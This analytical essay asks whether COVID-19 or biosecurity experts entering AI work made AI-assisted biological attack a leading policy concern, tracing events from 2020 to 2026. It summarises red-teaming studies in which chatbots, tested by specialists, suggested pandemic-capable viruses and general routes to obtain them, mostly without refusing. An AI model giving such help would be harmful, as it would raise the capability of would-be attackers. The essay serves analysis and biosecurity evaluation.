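# Did COVID-19 make biological risk a leading concern about AI?

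## How AI biological risk became a leading concern after 2022

AI biological risk is the danger that artificial intelligence will help someone start a disease outbreak or build a biological weapon. It was a subject for specialists until late 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. Within a year, the head of a rival company had spoken about the danger in the US Senate, and Britain's prime minister and America's vice-president had publicly warned of it. Since then, AI companies have tested their models for this risk before release, governments have set up institutes that run their own tests, and philanthropic funders of AI safety have paid for work on it.

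The concern grew just after COVID-19, which caused nearly 29 million deaths by the estimate in *AI and the Evolution of Biological National Security Risks* (2024), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS. The obvious explanation is therefore pandemic salience, meaning that COVID-19 and the disputes around it made pandemics and engineered diseases come to mind more readily. The main rival explanation is expert entry, meaning that biosecurity specialists (people who work on preventing outbreaks, laboratory accidents and biological attacks) moved into AI companies, evaluation groups and AI policy. A third explanation is that the concern grew mostly because AI models became better at biology and institutions needed a danger they could define and measure.

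### Uplift, outbreaks and two kinds of AI system

AI biological uplift is the added ability to cause biological harm that a person gains from an AI system, compared with what they could do without it. Uplift therefore depends on this baseline as well as the model. A chatbot that repeats a fact anyone can find in a textbook gives no uplift, however alarming the reply looks. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* quotes a February 2026 research paper that set the baseline at "internet-only resources". That baseline is not zero, because even non-experts could cause biological harm without AI, according to CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University. Uplift also varies with the user, since a novice may gain a good deal from an explanation that a trained virologist does not need.

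Outbreaks are classed as natural, accidental or deliberate, depending on how the pathogen reaches people. In a natural outbreak, it comes from animals or the environment without any laboratory involvement. In an accidental one, people who hold or study it release it unintentionally. In a deliberate one, somebody releases it to do harm. Ashish Jha, who coordinated the Biden administration's COVID-19 response, told Axios in *A convergence of biological risks* that he worries most about "an accidental release from a deliberate program". That would count as an accident, even if the programme existed to make weapons.

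Scientists and governments still dispute whether COVID-19 had a natural origin or entered the human population through a research accident, as the lab-leak hypothesis holds. Most warnings about AI concern deliberate attacks instead. COVID-19 showed what a pandemic does to a society, and the argument over its origin made laboratory accidents a topic of ordinary conversation, but neither gave the public an example of a terrorist succeeding with a disease. Americans still have to go back to the anthrax letters of 2001 for an example of a deliberate release. A person could therefore have come out of 2020 terrified of pandemics but no more worried about bioterrorism than before. Anyone who argues that COVID-19 led to fear of AI-assisted attacks has to explain how fear of pandemics became fear of bioterrorism.

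Concerns about AI and biological risk involve two kinds of system. General language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, answer questions on any subject in ordinary language, and newer ones also work as agents that carry out long tasks. Biological design tools are specialised models that learn from biological data and propose new molecules or genetic sequences. The main worry about language models is that more people could attempt an attack with their help, while the main worry about design tools is that a skilled team could use them to make something more dangerous than it otherwise could. CNAS called the first concern the most pressing and described much of the second as speculative.

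The concern that AI could help design dangerous viruses has become less speculative since 2023. In August 2026, according to Hindustan Times, Stanford University and the Arc Institute reported that 16 genomes designed by AI had produced working viruses. These viruses infect bacteria, and a virus that infects people is much harder to design. CSET stresses that someone must also make the designed virus in a laboratory before it can hurt anyone. The alarm of 2023 came before these results and followed the release of a chatbot, and it was mostly about what untrained people might learn from general models.

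### From 2020 to the end of 2026

Companies, legislators and heads of government took up the concern in quick succession. CNAS collected the statements and studies from 2023 and early 2024, and later reporting covers what followed.

- **March 2020:** The World Health Organization described COVID-19 as a pandemic.
- **May 2021:** President Joe Biden ordered US intelligence agencies to report on whether the virus came from an infected animal or a laboratory accident.
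- **November 2022:** OpenAI released ChatGPT.
- **June 2023:** Emily Soice and colleagues posted a study of whether chatbots could open risky biotechnology to more people.
- **July 2023:** Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, told a Senate subcommittee that AI might put large-scale biological attack within reach of many more people in two to three years.
- **September 2023:** Prime Minister Rishi Sunak feared that only a "small window" remained before AI transformed what bioterrorists could do.
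- **October 2023:** Biden signed an executive order on AI that, among much else, required screening of synthetic DNA orders for federally funded research.
- **November 2023:** Vice-President Kamala Harris warned in London of "AI-formulated bio-weapons".
- **January 2024:** OpenAI and the research organisation RAND each published a test of how far language models help with planning a biological attack.
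- **May 2025:** Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model gave dangerous help with weapons of this kind.
- **13 October 2026:** Sir Ken McCallum, head of the British security service MI5, ranked bioweapons first among the ways people might misuse AI.
- **24 October 2026:** The British government announced an AI Biosecurity Lab.
- **November 2026:** The US government imposed new rules on ordering synthetic DNA, according to a *Science* report that Homeland Security Newswire listed.

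ChatGPT was released 32 months after the pandemic declaration. Amodei's testimony came eight months after that, and Harris's speech about three months later. This clustering in 2023 is evidence against COVID-19 having directly set off the concern, and is consistent with a new technology having done so. It doesn't explain why a new chatbot made people think of disease.

### Biology beside cyber risk in late 2026

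By late 2026, cybersecurity rivaled biology as a leading concern about AI. OpenAI rates its models' dangerous capabilities against two thresholds, High and the more severe Critical. It published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November, alongside two new models, GPT-6.2 Astra and the lighter GPT-6.2 Sol. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reported that both models reached Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology and chemistry. OpenAI defines the thresholds separately for each field, so the ratings don't measure danger on a common scale. Still, the company's strictest new default limits were on hacking.

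Outside testers also found a larger advance in hacking than in biology. The UK's AI Security Institute spent five months building a simulated company network and expected it to defeat every model released in 2026. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in all 12 attempts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, and the fastest run cost about $50. SecureBio, which tests AI models for biological misuse, reported in its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) that the model remained highly capable in biology but showed "mixed changes relative to earlier models". The AI blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, doubted that either model deserved a Critical grade for biology, though he was not confident.

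The harm done so far supports the same conclusion. AI-assisted hacking had already disrupted organisations when Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* noted in October that no public evidence showed an AI agent starting a bioweapons project by itself.

Biological risk nonetheless remained a leading concern. In the speech covered by LBC's *AI could give terrorists access to bioweapons if guardrails fail*, McCallum said AI was already "supercharging" the contest between hackers and defenders, while its effect on bioweapons was "not yet realised", but he still gave bioweapons more weight than any other misuse. The British funding package later that month was split almost evenly between biosecurity and cyber-defence. Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns* lists £100 million for the biosecurity lab, £65 million for disease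 surveillance and medical countermeasures, and £130 million for two cyber-defence projects. OpenAI and Anthropic promised the lab up to £200 million more, which the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) describes as computing power, model credits and technical support. One package is weak evidence of how a government ranks its fears, particularly as the lab is also meant to speed up vaccines and treatments.

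Cyber risk ranks higher on demonstrated capability and damage, while biological risk ranks at least as high on expected severity. This ranking makes sense if a successful biological attack could kill millions, because even a small chance of such a loss can outweigh a series of costly hacks. But people whose sense of the worst case came from the pandemic in 2020 would probably rank the risks the same way, so the ranking alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

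### What needs explaining

An explanation has to account for why biology became the standard example of catastrophic misuse. Language models also write propaganda, find software flaws and answer questions about chemistry, and any of these might have become the standard example instead.

Any explanation of the concern has to account for where it took hold. Health ministries and hospitals dealt with COVID-19 most directly, but AI companies, AI testing institutes and AI safety funders ranked AI-assisted biological attack among their top concerns. CNAS judged that the United States had made only limited progress in guarding against a biological catastrophe worse than COVID-19. If the pandemic had just made everyone more afraid of disease, ordinary biodefence should have benefited too.

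COVID-19 alone does not easily explain the timing, because fear of pandemics presumably peaked in 2020 and 2021, while concern about AI biological risk arrived in 2023. The release of ChatGPT could explain the timing, but ChatGPT has no particular connection with biology. Biosecurity specialists could be the reason the concern focused on biology, though their warnings of catastrophic pandemics went back decades and so don't explain why it arose in 2023. No single explanation covers everything, so they have to be compared by how much each explains.

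### What it means to explain more

One cause explains more than another if its absence would have changed the outcome more. The outcome here is how prominent biology was among the dangers that AI companies, governments and safety funders worried about from 2023 onwards. We can compare the causes by imagining two worlds, both of which still have ChatGPT and the later progress in AI.

In the first hypothetical world, SARS-CoV-2 never spreads, but biosecurity specialists still move into AI work, as they really did. They can cite the anthrax letters and the Soviet weapons programme, but no recent pandemic. If companies and ministers would have listened to them anyway, COVID-19 explains little of the concern about AI biological risk.

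In the second scenario, the pandemic happens and no biosecurity specialists enter AI work. Executives and ministers still remember lockdowns when the chatbots arrive, but nobody on hand can say which biological tasks would matter to an attacker or write a test for them. If concern about AI would then have stayed vague, or settled on hacking and propaganda, specialists entering the field explains much of why biological risk became a leading concern.

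The influence of experts is hard to separate from that of COVID-19, because the pandemic led some of them into the field. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026), Steph Guerra, a biologist at RAND, recounts that she had trained in cancer research and had worked in the federal government for about six months when COVID-19 struck. She turned to biosecurity because of it, and later built up the government's capacity to test AI models for national security risks at NIST, the US standards agency. Without the pandemic, she might never have entered the field. There are therefore two ways to imagine a world without COVID-19. One keeps every expert in place and isolates the pandemic's other effects, such as making audiences receptive. The other also removes the experts it recruited, and so captures its full effect. A single career cannot show how much the two differ, but anyone who credits the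 experts and not COVID-19 has to assume that cases like Guerra's were rare.

It would be convenient to finish with percentages, say 30 for the pandemic and 70 for the experts. Causes that strengthen each other do not allow it. Suppose prominence runs from 0 to 10, with these invented scores:

| | Experts enter AI work | No expert entry |
|---|---|---|
| **Pandemic** | 8 | 2 |
| **No pandemic** | 6 | 1 |

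In this example, removing the pandemic lowers the figure by two points and removing the experts lowers it by six, so the experts explain more. Swapping the 6 and the 2 would reverse that result. The two losses add up to eight points, but the difference between having neither cause and having both is seven. The pandemic's share also depends on the order of counting. It adds one point if counted first, from 1 to 2, and two points if counted after the experts, from 6 to 8. If neither cause has any effect without the other, removing either one removes the entire effect, so each has an equal claim to 100 per cent of it.

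Some causes are triggers, which set off an outcome at a particular moment. Others are enabling conditions, which let another cause take effect or strengthen it but don't produce the outcome alone, as dry grass worsens the fire from a dropped cigarette. Based on timing, ChatGPT is a good candidate for the trigger, and COVID-19, if it mattered, was more likely an enabling condition. The arrival of specialists could be either, depending on whether their first tests of chatbots started the alarm or shaped alarm that already existed.

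Calling the pandemic an enabling condition does not establish how important it was. Several companies were developing language models in 2022, so if OpenAI had held ChatGPT back, another chatbot would probably have caused a similar stir before long. It is harder to name a substitute for the pandemic. But on a timeline, an earlier event that had no effect looks the same as an enabling condition. Showing that COVID-19 contributed requires evidence that it made some other cause more effective, such as specialists winning support after 2020 for arguments that had failed before, or officials acting on AI because of what they had seen in the pandemic.

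## The case that the pandemic made biological catastrophe vivid

People judge how likely a danger is partly by how easily they can think of an example. A pandemic that closed schools and killed millions should therefore have made biological catastrophe feel more likely, including to the people who later decided which dangers of AI deserved attention. This salience explanation rests on one idea from psychology and two from political science, and each fits COVID-19 less neatly than it first appears to.

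### How ease of recall becomes a judgement of risk

Psychologists call this mental shortcut the availability heuristic. Tversky and Kahneman (1973) reported ten studies of it in *Availability*. In one, volunteers at Stanford University listened to a recording of 39 names, 19 of very famous people of one sex and 20 of less famous people of the other. Some volunteers wrote down every name they could remember, and on average they recalled 12.3 of the famous names and 8.4 of the others. Another 99 volunteers judged whether the recording contained more men or more women, and 80 of them wrongly chose the sex with the famous names.

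Fame had nothing to do with the question, and the volunteers had just heard the whole list. Tversky and Kahneman concluded that people judge how many examples there are by how easily they remember them. Another study asked 152 people about five letters, including K, that are more common as the third letter of an English word than as the first. Of these people, 105 thought most of the five were more common as the first letter. Paying people for accuracy in a follow-up made no difference, so higher stakes don't necessarily help.

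All ten studies asked questions whose answers could be counted, but nobody can count how often chatbots lead to pandemics. Tversky and Kahneman ran no experiment on one-off events like these. They conjectured that people try to imagine a story that ends in the event, and judge the event more probable if the story comes easily. One of their examples is a film about an accidental nuclear war, which makes viewers think such a war is more likely even though none has ever happened.

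This account fits an AI-assisted attack well. In 2019, most people who tried to imagine one would have had to invent every stage. After 2020, they could picture the resulting pandemic from memory, with full hospitals, closed borders and empty streets. ChatGPT then gave them a way to picture how it might start, with a machine that would answer anyone's questions. Tversky and Kahneman also suspected that people consider only the simplest scenarios when an event depends on many things at once. A scenario in which a stranger asks a chatbot and a pandemic follows is very simple, because it leaves out the laboratory work in between.

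### From a disaster to a policy

Fear alone does not produce a law or a testing institute. The political scientist John Kingdon argued in 1984 that three things must first coincide: officials are paying attention to a problem, somebody has a workable proposal, and the politics, including the national mood, are favourable. He called the short period when this happens a policy window. Most windows close before anyone uses them. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) add that the proposal may have to exist before officials start paying attention, because their attention often moves on before anyone can design one.

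Kingdon also coined the term "focusing event" for a disaster that draws officials' attention to a problem. The political scientist Thomas Birkland later defined it strictly enough to measure such events. By his definition, a focusing event is sudden and fairly rare, and it does harm or reveals possible harm to a particular place or community. The public and policymakers also learn of it at almost the same time. The 1989 *Exxon Valdez* oil spill is a standard case. It broke a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act a year later.

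Birkland (1998), in *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, found that interest groups often try to expand or contain an issue after a disaster. They can present an oil spill as a problem with one ship or with a whole industry. Different groups could likewise present COVID-19 as a problem of hospital capacity, wildlife markets, laboratories or weapons.

The pandemic barely qualifies as a focusing event by Birkland's definition. DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues (2021), in *During Disaster*, found that it was rare and harmful, but that it unfolded over months, struck the whole world, and was known to American officials before the public had heard much about it. It still took over the agenda as a focusing event would. DeLeo and colleagues counted mentions of COVID-19 and four earlier diseases in the *Congressional Record* and the *New York Times* from 1995 to August 2020. They estimated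 that each additional 1.7 million COVID-19 cases, one standard deviation in their data, was associated with almost 70 per cent more entries in the *Record* and over 300 per cent more stories in the *Times*. The estimates cover only the first nine months of the pandemic.

Congress used that attention mostly to provide relief. It passed eleven laws on COVID-19 between March and August 2020, including an $8.3 billion health package and a $2 trillion economic one. DeLeo and colleagues judged that none of these laws tried to change institutions to prevent a similar crisis. They expected reform to follow once the pandemic receded, but in 2024 CNAS still found only limited progress. If COVID-19 created an opportunity for policy on engineered pandemics, legislators seem to have missed most of it.

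The salience explanation is more plausible if ChatGPT opened the policy window for AI and the pandemic influenced which fears about AI gained attention. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis describe Kingdon's theory as an account of policymaking when people can think about the same problem in more than one way. Dangerous chatbots were such a problem in 2023, and the memory of COVID-19 may have made ministers more likely to think of the danger in terms of disease. Kingdon's theory allows for this, because he counted powerful symbols and policymakers' personal experience, as well as disasters, among the things that draw attention to a problem. Every official in 2023 had lived through the pandemic, even though it had mostly left the news by then.

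### Different routes for the public, officials and funders

The most direct route from the pandemic to concern about AI is through the public. People who remember the pandemic hear that a chatbot might help someone start another and find the claim easy to believe, and politicians then notice the public mood. A journalist or politician still has to connect chatbots with disease, but no biosecurity specialist has to persuade anyone.

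Officials had plans and organisations as well as memories of the pandemic. Those who worked on pandemic response or biodefence could add AI to a programme they already ran, which is much easier than starting one. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, a panel based at the Atlantic Council think tank, held a meeting in June 2026 called "Pandora's Prompt". It then made AI the sixteenth technology priority in its existing Apollo Program for Biodefense, according to its *AI is the next major biodefense tech priority* (2026). This is a good example of an existing proposal being extended to a new problem, but it came three years after the alarm of 2023, so it can't show how that alarm began.

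These theories describe philanthropic funders poorly, because funders don't need votes or a favourable national mood, and some deliberately look for dangers that others neglect. A pandemic could even lead such a funder to leave biosecurity if governments seemed likely to spend heavily on it. The salience explanation holds only if COVID-19 raised funders' estimates of the danger or convinced them that governments would not deal with it. Interviews with biosecurity organisations in 2020 are better evidence on that question than any theory of how legislatures behave.

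### COVID-19 as a unit of harm

The most direct evidence for the salience explanation is how often people writing about AI and biology bring up the pandemic. CNAS opened both the summary and the introduction of its August 2024 report with COVID-19, then pointed out that a deadlier or more contagious virus would have done far more damage. In the press release, CNAS (2024) warned of threats "far exceeding the impact of COVID-19". Its notice for a panel discussion of the report began "In the wake of a global pandemic".

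Others use the pandemic as a measure of how severe a future biological catastrophe could be. Tom Inglesby directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, which studies epidemics and biological threats. In The Cipher Brief's *Assessing the Dangers of AI and Biosecurity*, an interview from late 2024, he asked how to ensure that the next chatbot would not make "Covid-times-10" easier to design. *Biosecurity and AI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes scenarios ranging from a virus on the level of flu to a pandemic worse than Covid. The comparison is useful because few readers have a feeling for the difference between 30 million deaths and 300 million, but they remember COVID-19 and can try to imagine something ten times worse.

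The best-known example is more ambiguous. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority alongside other societal-scale ...". The Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind among the signatories. The statement presents AI and pandemics as separate dangers of comparable importance and does not suggest that AI might cause a pandemic.

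Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, did make that connection elsewhere. Bova (2023), in *Read This Terrifying One-Sentence Statement About AI's Threat to Humanity*, reports that Hendrycks's list of ways AI could cause large-scale harm included bioweapons deadlier than natural pandemics. In the press release, though, he used COVID-19 to argue for preparing early, an argument that applies to every danger from AI. "Pandemics were not on the public's radar before COVID-19," he said, and he wanted institutions in place before AI caught people off guard too.

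The statement's purpose helps explain why it mentions pandemics. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) quotes the preamble, which presented the statement as a way to "open up discussion" of risks people found hard to voice. For that, its drafters needed comparisons everyone would recognise at once. One news story, *AI poses risk of extinction, tech leaders warn in open letter*, changed "pandemics" to "COVID-like pandemics".

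### Why the comparisons don't establish a cause

An author who has feared engineered diseases for twenty years will still choose an example that readers know. Inglesby told The Cipher Brief that his centre had "always been worried" about the misuse of leading-edge science, and he described AI as accelerating that older problem. In the same interview he twice mentioned the Andromeda Strain, the alien microbe in Michael Crichton's 1969 novel, but this does not suggest that the novel made him worry about AI.

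References to COVID-19 were also very common after 2020. DeLeo and colleagues found scores of academic articles that called the pandemic a focusing event, in fields as distant from biodefence as housing, immigration and education. BlueDot Impact's *Enhancing biosecurity with AI agents*, which is about how language models could help biosecurity workers, begins its introduction with COVID-19 too.

A mention of COVID-19 is weak evidence that the pandemic persuaded an author to worry about biological attack. Suppose, for illustration, that 90 per cent of authors whom the pandemic persuaded would mention it, as would 80 per cent of those who were already worried. A mention would then raise the odds that the pandemic persuaded the author by a factor of only 90/80, or 1.125. A change in the same author's views between 2019 and 2021 would be much stronger evidence.

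In 2015, writers could already describe a catastrophe by citing earlier pandemics. CNAS notes that 70 to 150 million people would die if a pandemic killed the same share of today's population as the 1918 influenza did, and it also cites the Black Death and the Plague of Justinian. COVID-19 had the advantage that readers had lived through it.

The comparison may still have influenced those readers, even if it did not change the writers' own views. This version of the explanation is more modest and, I think, more plausible on the evidence of the texts alone. It would also be fairly easy to test. Researchers could give one group of readers a warning about "ten COVID-19s" and another group the same warning expressed as a number of deaths, then compare how seriously each group took it.

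### Would a natural pandemic make people fear an attack?

People often prepare for the last disaster. Tversky and Kahneman quote a 1962 study by Robert Kates, who found people on flood plains to be "very much prisoners of their experience". Recent floods seemed to limit the size of the losses that managers thought they should worry about. By the same logic, COVID-19 should have made people worry about another natural virus of similar severity, rather than biological weapons or a pandemic ten times worse.

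One reply is that a deliberate pandemic would look much like COVID-19 except in how it began, so people need only imagine a different origin. *Impact of AI on National Biosecurity*, the Homeland Security Digital Library's summary of the CNAS report, makes this change in a sentence about what would happen if the next catastrophe were deadlier, more transmissible or "spread with purposeful and malicious intent". The lab-leak hypothesis may have made a deliberate pandemic even easier to imagine, because it attributes COVID-19's origin to human activity. The film about nuclear war also suggests that people can come to fear something that has no precedent.

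This makes it plausible that people went from fearing natural outbreaks to fearing attacks, but it doesn't show that many did. Tversky and Kahneman tested memory for names, letters and pairs of words, but did not test whether fear of one kind of catastrophe spreads to another. If fear does spread to similar catastrophes, natural outbreaks should also have gained at least as much attention as attacks, since they resemble COVID-19 more closely. Yet Batalis (2024) observed in *Anticipating Biological Risk*, a CSET paper, that recent news and policy discussion had focused on biological threats involving AI, a focus that memory of a pandemic does not explain.

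Kates's upper limit is also a problem for this explanation. Inglesby and CNAS treat COVID-19 as a starting point and warn of something much larger. They must rely on more than memory, such as knowledge of older plagues or a view about what scientists could build, and specialists are the most likely to have either.

The pandemic may even have made people less attentive to disasters. *Focusing Events, Agenda Setting, and Narrative Numbing*, an article whose abstract appeared in May 2026, used Google searches to measure public interest in 18 hurricanes, six each from before, during and after the pandemic. Interest was significantly lower during and after the pandemic than before it. The article attributes this to political polarisation and the sheer amount of information and misinformation that came with COVID-19. Six storms per period is a small sample, and people may tire of hurricanes while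 growing more afraid of disease. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that a terrible event always makes the public more alert.

### Bias or learning

A second objection is that COVID-19 did increase concern, but that this was not a mental error. Tversky and Kahneman themselves regarded availability as a useful clue to how common something is, because common events are usually easier to remember. It causes bias when something irrelevant, such as fame, makes examples easier to recall. On this view, people who changed their estimates of biological risk only as far as the pandemic's evidence justified were learning from it.

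The pandemic gave people good reason to doubt that rich countries would stop a new disease early. CNAS points to the vast economic damage and the US government's inability to contain a major outbreak. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard University, warns that health systems still often identify threats only after they have begun to spread.

How much more worried about attacks they should have become depends on which part of the risk the evidence concerns. A simple way to divide it up is:

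expected deaths per year = attempts per year × chance that an attempt starts an outbreak × deaths if it does

COVID-19 was mainly evidence about the last term. If someone learned from it that an outbreak would kill twice as many people as they had assumed, their estimate of expected deaths should double. If vivid memories also led them to double the other two terms, the estimate would rise eightfold, making it four times as high as the evidence supports. But would-be attackers watched the pandemic too, and may have learned from it how much damage a virus can do, so a somewhat higher figure for attempts could be reasonable.

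Someone learning from the pandemic would also have counted the good news. CNAS has elsewhere credited Operation Warp Speed, the American vaccine programme, with showing that the government can direct biotechnology towards a shared goal. Fast vaccines should lower the expected number of deaths, while slow detection should raise it. Someone who took only the lesson about slow detection from 2020 was probably reacting to how frightening the pandemic was.

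A sharp rise in concern after a disaster doesn't prove overreaction. Birkland (2009) notes that attention to terrorism was arguably too low before the attacks of 11 September 2001. He also describes the pressure on governments to "do something" after such events, and asks whether they learn the right lessons. A government may have paid too little attention to a risk before a disaster and still choose the wrong remedy afterwards.

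If people learned from COVID-19 rather than being biased by it, the pandemic was still a cause of their concern about AI, and that concern was more reasonable. But people who had learned that detection is weak and responses are slow should have wanted better defences against every kind of outbreak, not only those that a chatbot might help to start.

### What the explanation predicts

If vivid memories of the pandemic drove the concern, fear of biological attack should have risen in 2020 or 2021, before ChatGPT existed. People would have feared bioterrorism in general, since few had any reason to connect it with AI. This can be tested with surveys from those years. A defender could respond that the pandemic only made the later concern possible and had no effect until chatbots arrived, but then the explanation would no longer predict an early rise.

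Concern should also have grown among people whom biosecurity experts never reached, such as voters who don't follow technology policy, legislators without specialist advisers, and people in countries that suffered badly from COVID-19 but have few biosecurity organisations. Other things being equal, people in places the pandemic hit hard should be more worried than people in places it affected less. If concern appeared only where specialists were at work, the entry of experts would be the better explanation.

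The concern should then have faded. Tversky and Kahneman describe how people's sense of danger rises temporarily after they see an overturned car by the road. In 1972, the economist Anthony Downs described a similar cycle in politics, in which people become alarmed at a newly discovered problem, then lose interest as they realise what a solution would cost. By late 2026, more than six years after the pandemic began, its effect on the public should have been much weaker, unless something kept renewing it, such as the argument over the virus's origin.

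Institutions can stay concerned for longer than the public. DeLeo and colleagues point out that Birkland, unlike Downs, thought disasters could permanently change institutions and attitudes, as the attacks of 2001 changed airport security. MI5's warning and Britain's new laboratory in October 2026 therefore don't refute the salience explanation, despite coming so late. If that explanation is right, concern should fade first among the public. If companies and governments became more worried about AI and biology while the public's fear of disease was declining, something other than vivid memory must have caused their worry.

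## The case that biosecurity experts put the risk on the agenda

The people who first publicly connected chatbots with disease, in 2023, were mostly biosecurity specialists, or executives who had just spent months working with them. Memories of COVID-19 do not explain why it was them. The expert-entry explanation credits these people with making AI biological risk a priority. Its best evidence is a short chain of events that began with a classroom exercise and a company's private tests and led to warnings in the Senate and the White House.

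### An hour with chatbots at MIT

*Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha et al., 2023) describes an exercise in which non-scientists tested whether chatbots would help them cause a pandemic. Kevin Esvelt, of MIT and SecureBio, conceived the study, which took place in an MIT course called Safeguarding the Future. Students and instructors without graduate training in the sciences formed three groups of three or four. Each group had an hour with GPT-4 and several other chatbots.

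The chatbots suggested four viruses and gave general guidance on how somebody might obtain them, refusing only occasionally. Soice and colleagues concluded that language models would make pandemic viruses accessible to people with little or no laboratory training as soon as scientists had credibly identified such viruses. But they said that the one virus of the four that would certainly cause a pandemic if released was one non-scientists could not obtain. They thought the more accessible ones were unlikely to cause a pandemic even if released deliberately, and they accepted that chatbots could not yet guide a novice reliably through the whole process.

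The exercise couldn't show how much the chatbots had added, because no group worked without them and participants could also use search engines on their own devices. Soice and colleagues called it a qualitative classroom exercise, without detailed records or repeated prompts. The students were new to biology, but they had heard experts discuss deliberate pandemics beforehand, so specialists had already taught them what to worry about.

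Soice and colleagues proposed several remedies, including outside testing of large models before release and screening of all orders for synthetic DNA. They wrote that experts had known since 2006 that DNA screening was important. In Kingdon's terms, screening was a proposal that was ready before officials noticed a problem. Biden's executive order took up DNA screening four months after the paper, but the timing doesn't show that the classroom exercise prompted it.

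### Anthropic's tests with biosecurity specialists

A larger effort was already under way when the MIT paper appeared. Gryphon Scientific, a consultancy, had been working with AI developers since February 2023. Its executive chair was Rocco Casagrande, a biochemist and former United Nations weapons inspector. In *Written Statement by Rocco Casagrande, PhD* (2023), he recounts that Anthropic approached the firm to "red-team" its models, or attack them to find weaknesses.

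Casagrande's staff at Gryphon, who had advanced degrees in virology or microbiology, wrote several dozen questions about what someone would need to know at each stage of making a biological weapon. They put each question to the models at least ten times, because a language model can answer the same question differently each time. The models often made mistakes or invented things, but they answered almost every question accurately at least some of the time. Gryphon also tested versions that simulated models from several months or a year earlier, and these did significantly worse. Casagrande thought that if his team had done the study in 2022, it would probably have judged the risk low.

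Anthropic's *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023) reports that the company spent more than 150 hours over six months testing its model with biosecurity experts. The model they tested lacked the public version's protective monitoring. Anthropic thought its models' effect on an attacker's abilities was probably small but growing fast, and that the danger could become real within two or three years.

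Because of these results, Anthropic changed how it trained its models, added filters to the one it offered the public, and began building a team for this kind of testing. Gryphon then gathered more than 20 biosecurity experts to describe the kinds of misuse that Anthropic should train its models not to assist. Outsiders had to take the findings largely on trust, since Anthropic was assessing its own product and kept the sensitive details private.

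Anthropic approached Gryphon first, so somebody at the company evidently considered biology worth testing within a few months of ChatGPT's release. Gryphon supplied a method and evidence, but it did not have to persuade Anthropic to look into the risk.

### What Amodei told the Senate

Dario Amodei presented the results to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on 25 July 2023, the day before Anthropic published its account. In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (2023), he divided the dangers of AI into three periods. He put bias and misinformation in the first and the loss of control over powerful systems in the last, and asked senators to concentrate on the two to three years in between. He thought the long-term dangers were too abstract and distant for policymakers to tackle easily, and suggested that work on nearer ones would be good practice for the later ones.

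His main example of a nearer danger was biological attack. He reported that models could already fill in some of the steps that an attacker could not learn from Google or a textbook, though incompletely and unreliably. He extrapolated from the pace of progress that they might soon fill in all of them.

Two prominent AI scientists, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, testified at the same hearing. Bengio called for international controls similar to those on nuclear technology, and Russell stressed how hard AI is to understand and control, according to the Indianapolis Business Journal's *AI leaders warn Congress the technology could be used to create bioweapons*. Yet Reuters' *US senators express bipartisan alarm about AI, focusing on biological attack* (2023) reported that senators of both parties concentrated on the possibility of a biological attack. Of the warnings given that day, this was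 the one that came with specialists' test results.

Amodei asked Congress to require safety tests for new models, with biological misuse among the first things to test for. He suggested that NIST oversee the tests, and Steph Guerra later built up such testing there.

Officials in Washington had heard the warning and accepted biology as a priority before Amodei publicised it at the hearing. Jason Matheny, the chief executive of RAND, had raised similar concerns with the Senate in March, and Anthropic had briefed government officials, who, Amodei said, all found the results disquieting. Four days before the hearing, AI companies had promised at the White House to test their systems for major risks "such as biosecurity and cybersecurity".

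### Test tubes at the White House

Casagrande also briefed officials himself. Bloomberg Law's *AI-Made Bioweapons Are Washington’s Latest Security Obsession* (2024) reports that he brought a dozen test tubes onto the White House grounds. They held ingredients that could have caused a pandemic if combined correctly, and a chatbot had given him the recipe. RAND's *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap* (2026) dates the briefing to 2023 and says the tubes sent "a powerful message" to security officials.

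The tubes made the danger easy to picture. Casagrande was an expert, but he seems to have won attention partly through the mental shortcut that the salience explanation relies on. The tubes were much less effective as evidence of uplift, because they could not show whether a novice would have known what to do with the contents.

The RAND commentary presents the briefing as a demonstration that AI had "collapsed the barriers" to engineering devastating bioweapons. Casagrande was more careful in his written statement to a Senate forum on AI in December 2023. He thought the models of the time might make too many errors to support a scientific programme with many steps. He also acknowledged that nobody had yet run a large enough experiment to establish how much the models would help an attacker.

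Anthropic's account, Amodei's testimony and Casagrande's statement all describe much the same testing, and the White House briefing probably drew on it too, so they should not count as separate confirmations of the danger. They do show how widely a few specialists could spread one set of results in a year, and how much depended on Anthropic's decision in early 2023 to have its models tested for biological risk.

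### Funded advisers and fellows in Washington

In October 2023, Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that Open Philanthropy helped create in 2022, had placed the fellows. Open Philanthropy is financed mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It is close to effective altruism, a movement that uses data to guide giving and focuses particularly on threats to human survival.

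Three senators leading work on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow for AI or biosecurity. Richard Blumenthal, who had chaired Amodei's hearing, also had one, who had come straight from OpenAI. Open Philanthropy also funded RAND, CSET and CNAS, three of the think tanks that have done most to describe AI biological risk to policymakers.

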